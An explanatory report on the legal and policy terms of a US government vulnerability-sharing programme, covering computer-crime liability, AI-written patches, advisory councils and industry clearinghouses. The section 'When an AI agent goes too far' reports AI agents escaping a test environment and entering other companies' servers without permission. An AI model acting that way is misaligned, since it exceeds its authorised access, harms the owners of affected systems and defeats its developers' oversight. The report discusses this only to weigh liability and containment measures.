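Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The testing must aim to find or fix a flaw and be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to improve security. A researcher who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

K&L Gates treated the policy as current on 29 July 2026 but called its protection "more fragile" than that for companies that share information under the 2015 Act. Any administration can revise the policy without Congress, so a researcher should read the current version in the Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for prosecutors, before testing a live system.

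The policy applies only to federal prosecutors. States have their own computer-crime laws, and a state prosecutor can bring charges over research that federal prosecutors would decline to prosecute. The system's owner can also sue under the CFAA, usually by showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts towards that amount, so an owner could reach it by hiring a security firm for a few days. The 2015 Act's immunity for sharing a report would not cover an earlier illegal test.

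Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order creates no new crime and does not withdraw the policy on good-faith research. Still, a prosecutor deciding whether a researcher acted carefully may look harder at a case involving an AI agent.

Researchers are better protected when a company authorises testing in its disclosure policy and promises not to sue, because this permission helps against both criminal charges and lawsuits. But the company can authorise tests only on systems it controls, so a bank's policy does not allow a researcher to follow a connection into a supplier's network.

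Federal channels allow researchers to report under a pseudonym, but this protects them less than they may expect, because anyone who uses a commercial AI model leaves records with its developer. Anthropic, for example, required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. While a developer still has such records, a court could order it to hand them over.

### When an AI agent goes too far

*Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, July 2026) reported that Anthropic had examined its models after OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. Intent matters in such cases because the CFAA's main offences require intentional or knowing conduct. A developer that tried to confine its agent to a test environment could argue that it did not intend to access anyone else's computer. That argument would be much weaker if the agent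 had escaped the same way before and the developer had not fixed the problem.

No American court appears to have decided how the CFAA's intent requirement applies to an agent that acts outside its instructions. Even if the developer committed no crime, the owner of an affected system could still sue for negligence. Testing without an internet connection is the safest approach. When a test has to involve a live system, the developer should restrict the agent to approved addresses and have a person who can stop it.

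### Who answers for a false report

A false report sent privately to a maintainer wastes time but is unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit. The risk grows if Gold Eagle passes the report on and customers stop buying the product. The software's maker could then sue the finder for making false statements that damaged its business. The maker would usually have to show that the finder knew the report was false or was reckless about the truth, and that the report cost it money. It would struggle to win such a claim over an honest mistake made after careful checking.

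Anthropic's procedures would give it some evidence of care. It pays outside security firms to check findings and, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), marks reports it later withdraws. For each finding, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a code calculated from the report that changes if anyone alters the text. The company can later use the hash to prove what it had written by a certain date. The same record could also help an opponent show that Anthropic knew of a flaw months before warning a customer.

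Recipients do not always want every finding checked first. After Anthropic had validated several Firefox flaws by hand, Mozilla encouraged it to submit the rest in bulk without validating each one. A developer that receives such a request should keep a copy, which would make it harder for the recipient to complain later that the reports were unchecked. The request would not bind other companies, so the developer should clearly label unvalidated findings before sending them to Gold Eagle.

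A scan that wrongly finds no problems could do more harm than a false alarm. Other teams in Gold Eagle may not check a library themselves after one model has scanned it. If attackers then used a flaw that the model missed, an operator might claim that it had relied on the result. Whoever ran the scan could answer that no scan can prove software safe, particularly if they had stated what the model did and did not check. No court appears to have considered such a claim against an AI developer.

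### Who answers for a faulty AI-written patch

Claude wrote a proposed patch for the first Firefox flaw, and Anthropic's staff checked it and sent it to Mozilla with the report. If a patch like this broke customers' systems, the developer who proposed it, the maintainer who accepted it, and the operator who installed it without testing might share responsibility. A court would probably ask what each could reasonably have checked. No American decision appears to settle how to divide the blame when a model wrote the code.

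The developer's best defence is that the maintainer reviewed the patch and decided to use it. This defence is stronger when the maintainer is a large company with a testing team than when it is a volunteer who trusted an urgent report from a famous laboratory. The developer could strengthen it by supplying test results and describing what it had not tested. The CFAA excludes lawsuits over negligently designed software, so it would not help the injured customer much, and the customer would have to rely on a contract or ordinary negligence law.

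Gold Eagle's joint team adds another possible defendant. If a federal engineer wrote the faulty patch, the customer would normally have to sue the United States rather than the engineer. The government is immune from claims over many policy judgments, and that immunity could cover a decision to fix one flaw before another. It less clearly covers a simple coding mistake. If a company had lent the engineer to the team, the customer might sue the company instead, so a developer should settle who pays for such mistakes before it sends staff.

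## How companies could influence the terms

A company that wants to influence Gold Eagle's terms has a reason to act early, because the government is more likely to change a draft than an agreement that other companies have already signed. Early participants' working practices may also become the basis for later rules. But the open-source partners and infrastructure companies that the White House credited with building the system may have settled some of the design before anyone else could comment.

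### What the law firms advised

K&L Gates came closest to recommending that companies try to influence the terms. The firm suggested that companies, particularly banks and infrastructure operators, consider engaging now with officials they already know at Treasury, CISA or the Department of War. This works best for a company with a specific request, such as a bank that wants a limit on how long it must keep a flaw from its customers. An official at one agency may not be able to speak for the others. For example, someone at CISA can explain how VINCE-NT handles a report, but probably can't promise that Treasury will accept a contract clause. The company should therefore put its request in writing and ask who has the authority to agree to it. The advice offers little to companies without contacts at these agencies, which probably include many small utilities.

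Mayer Brown advised companies to seek opportunities to participate where this would help them reduce cyber risk, and did not mention shaping the rules. But participants would learn things that outsiders can't, such as how long validation takes and whether alerts contain enough detail to act on. A complaint that cites 20 delayed reports is more persuasive than a general worry about delay. Submitting a few low-risk reports would give a company much of this experience while preserving the leverage it would lose by joining fully before negotiating.

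Steptoe focused on internal preparation. Besides its advice on reporting authority, lawyers, supplier contracts and records, the firm told companies to write criteria for referring a flaw to Gold Eagle and to add Gold Eagle's alerts to their risk registers. It also suggested drafting public statements in advance so that lawyers, press officers and security staff give the same account.

These steps would help a company work out what to ask for, though they would not influence the government directly. A hospital that records its repairs may find that it needs 20 days on average to test a patch for its medical devices, and it could use that figure to oppose a 14-day deadline. The work would be useful even if Gold Eagle failed, since the hospital also has to deal with flaws from other sources.

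### Why there may be no public consultation

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency making a binding rule to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones, a process called notice and comment. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so even a small company's comment can matter.

Gold Eagle probably falls outside this process. The Act does not apply to the president, so Executive Order 14409 needed no public comments. The Act also exempts general statements of policy and matters relating to contracts, so Treasury could probably write a participation agreement and offer it to companies without consulting anyone else.

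Companies lose this formal say largely because the programme is voluntary. To impose a patching duty on companies that had not agreed to one, the government would need authority from Congress and would normally have to invite comments. When CISA proposed its incident-reporting rule, commenters could press for narrower coverage, but the rule still appears to be unfinished more than two years later. The government launched Gold Eagle six weeks after the order. Officials can fairly argue that they could not have waited years, but a 30-day comment period on a short draft agreement would have added little delay.

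The Paperwork Reduction Act may provide a narrower way to comment. An agency must normally invite public comments before it puts the same questions to ten or more people, even if answering is voluntary. CISA followed this procedure for its existing disclosure programme and received approval from the White House budget office. A standard application form for Gold Eagle would probably need the same approval. Comments would mostly concern the questions and the time needed to answer them, so they would be a poor way to negotiate liability, but a company could use them to object to a question about its customers.

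### Advisory committees and private meetings

Most influence would therefore come through private talks. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 limits such talks when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get the group's collective advice. The agency must then normally write a charter, announce the meetings, open them to the public, choose a balanced membership and make the committee's papers available.

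FACA does not cover a bank's phone call to Treasury, or a meeting where each company gives only its own view. It would probably cover a standing panel of ten companies that Treasury asked to recommend an embargo period. It is less likely to cover a joint team of engineers who fix flaws, because the team's main work is operational.

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a committee from FACA. The department used this power in 2006 for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework under which infrastructure operators met officials in private. DHS (2006) cited an advisory council's warning that public disclosure would give enemies the information they needed to attack infrastructure effectively. DHS used the power again for a board on AI in critical infrastructure (Federal Register, 2024).

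The department terminated CIPAC in March 2025, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Smart Cities Dive reported that several industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government.

On 1 July 2026, two weeks before the Gold Eagle launch, the department established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and approves the members. Councils can cover single sectors, threats that affect several sectors, industries that span sectors, or regions. The programme will last two years unless the department renews it.

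ANCHOR-CI is also exempt from FACA. The 2006 notice shows that CIPAC had the same exemption, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents it as a key difference between the two. Smart Cities Dive identifies a more important difference: ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing organisation, told the publication that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.

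The public may be able to request a council's documents even when its meetings are private. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, points out that an exemption from FACA does not exempt records from the Freedom of Information Act. If a company sends a council its preferred contract terms, a competitor could request them. The 2015 Act would not protect the terms from disclosure, because a proposed contract clause is not a cyber threat indicator.

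The same piece mentions a possible council on AI threats, which would be a natural place to discuss Gold Eagle's terms. But ANCHOR-CI advises the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), while the Treasury Secretary leads Gold Eagle. Section 871 does not let Treasury exempt a committee of its own. Companies that persuaded CISA through a council could still need Treasury's agreement. The department does not appear to have announced a council for Gold Eagle.

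### Akrites, Athena and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Companies that dislike the government's terms can take their findings to an industry programme. Akrites and Athena are the two main ones for open-source software, and they work together.

| | Akrites | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation | Chainguard, a software security company |
| Members | AI developers, technology companies, banks and others | Banks, technology companies and security firms |
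| How to join | Contribute engineers or funding | Apply to Chainguard |
| Handling of reports | Checks them, removes duplicates and normally prepares a patch before contacting the maintainer | Removes duplicates, adds details and builds a repaired version under embargo |
| Help before disclosure | Promises to help infrastructure operators install patches | Gives members repaired versions 30 days early |
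| The permanent fix | Returns it to the original project on the maintainer's terms | Passes it to Akrites if the flaw affects the latest version |

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June. Its founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Citi, JPMorganChase and the Rust Foundation. They share one response team and one disclosure process. The Linux Foundation's announcement also promises coordination with government efforts but does not explain how this would work.

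Chainguard launched Athena the same month. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said in Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches across 500 open source projects* (2026) that he expected the first coordinated disclosures in about a month. According to Chainguard's *Athena*, the announcement that disclosures had begun came on 28 September, so they apparently took more than three months to start. By November the programme had more than two dozen members, including Cloudflare, Morgan Stanley and Palo Alto Networks, and had validated 21,175 previously unknown flaws.

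Some Athena members run networks or security products that can block an attack before the operator installs a patch. Chainguard expects this to protect organisations such as a rural water plant with one IT worker, even if they do nothing themselves. It would work only if the plant's traffic passes through one of those members' networks or its equipment uses one of their security products.

The Open Secure AI Alliance seems less useful as an alternative to Gold Eagle because it appears to supply tools rather than a place to send reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the alliance using AI tools to identify vulnerabilities, assess whether attackers could exploit them, and help with secure coding and patching.

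### Whether the alternatives give companies bargaining power

Companies that find flaws gain the most bargaining power from the industry programmes. Gold Eagle needs their findings, and experts told GovCIO Media & Research that its success depends on industry trusting it enough to share them. An AI developer can ask Treasury for a written limit on its liability and report flaws to Akrites in the meantime.

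Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* argues that leaving a clearinghouse is easy, because a participant can send new findings elsewhere and is free after one disclosure period. That is true of findings, but a company that relies on early patches loses them when it leaves. Chainguard sells repaired software, so it benefits if companies believe joining carries little risk.

An operator with no findings has much less leverage, because it has nothing to withhold. Large contributors have little reason to boycott Gold Eagle outright, since they can use several programmes at once. Anthropic, for example, has joined Akrites and committed to Gold Eagle.

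The industry programmes may be more useful as models. Treasury could adopt several of their practices:

- Prepare a patch before asking a maintainer to act.
- Give participants a fixed period of early access to repairs.
- Treat blocking an attack as an acceptable temporary measure when an operator can't install a patch.
- Return every fix to the original project.

Chainguard also suggests asking any clearinghouse how long it typically takes to turn a finding into a tested fix, and how many of its fixes reach the original software. The company promised to publish its own figures, but on its main Athena page it instead highlighted the number of validated flaws, a measure it had warned others not to rely on. Gold Eagle's participants should ask for the figures on fixes from the start.

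These practices are not ready-made contract clauses. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that confidentiality in private programmes may depend on contracts or terms of use. A company in Akrites or Athena can ask Treasury for wording similar to that in its own agreement, if the agreement allows it to share the text.

### What small operators and volunteers could lose

Large companies could use early access to write terms that suit them and burden everyone else. They already have several ways to speak to the government. JPMorganChase, for example, belongs to both Akrites and Athena. According to CyberMaterial, it also formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure with Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. That alliance grew out of a group that had advised the Biden and first Trump administrations on infrastructure security.

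These companies may support sensible goals that smaller ones can't meet. In the Akrites announcement, JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wanted to measure success by how many systems receive a patch rather than by when the patch comes out. This is a better measure of safety, but if Gold Eagle set a patching deadline based on it, a bank with a large security team could comply more easily than a utility with one IT employee. The utility would need a term allowing temporary protection while it waits for its supplier or a maintenance shutdown.

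Volunteer maintainers have a different worry, which came up in an argument about Akrites on the public oss-security mailing list. *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes a complaint by the developer Eli Schwartz, who had heard that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits. Schwartz also believed that Akrites would step in as "maintainer of last resort" if a project did not fix its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026) replied in the same thread with the official wording, which limits that role to critical packages with no active maintainer.

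After that correction, Pipping (2026) asked how many weeks without a fix, or without any changes to the code, would make a maintainer inactive. The next day Perron (2026), who directs the Akrites response team, promised to involve maintainers early and follow the existing procedures of bigger projects. Perron did not define "active" in that message, which left it unclear whether a volunteer who takes a two-month break would qualify.

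The maintainers could at least read Akrites' promise and challenge it in public, but Gold Eagle has published no equivalent text. The FACA exemption could make this worse, because it removes the duty to choose a balanced membership. The department has partly compensated by requiring ANCHOR-CI councils to include members of different sizes and locations and to represent rural infrastructure. This should help small utilities more than individual maintainers, who do not operate infrastructure and may not belong to any organisation that could nominate them.

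Letting large companies go first is defensible because they produce many of the findings and employ lawyers who will notice gaps in a contract. Some of what they want, such as protection from lawsuits, would also help smaller participants. The interests of large and small participants are most likely to differ over patching deadlines, early warnings and the cost of taking part, so the government should hear from small operators and maintainers directly on those points.

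Treasury could publish draft terms and invite comments, even though no law appears to require it. Officials have good reason to discuss unpatched flaws in private, but an attacker would learn little from the length of an embargo or a clause on leaving the programme. Until Treasury publishes a draft, a small utility could probably best influence the terms through WaterISAC or an ANCHOR-CI council. A volunteer developer could ask a software foundation to raise concerns, though Schwartz's complaint shows that not every developer trusts the Linux Foundation to speak for them.

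### Whether industry comments have changed anything

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that industry comments changed Gold Eagle's terms. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change, because the government has published neither a draft nor a final agreement. The closest candidate is CISA's fact sheet of 14 August, which explained how Gold Eagle fits with ordinary disclosure. Mayer Brown and K&L Gates had raised that question about two weeks earlier, but CISA may well have planned to explain this anyway.

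Industry pressure probably helped restore the infrastructure councils. Operators objected when the department ended CIPAC, and a source told CyberScoop that the new Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, sympathised with them and wanted to repair the relationship. But the replacement took nearly 16 months and lacked the liability protections that operators had valued. Jennifer Lyn Walker, WaterISAC's director of infrastructure cyber defence, told Smart Cities Dive that the missing protections and limited terms seemed "concerning".

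Three AI developers had a more direct opportunity to influence the terms when they reviewed the draft framework for early access to their models. The text is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers' comments changed it. A company that comments on Gold Eagle should keep a dated copy of its requests so it can compare them with any published terms.
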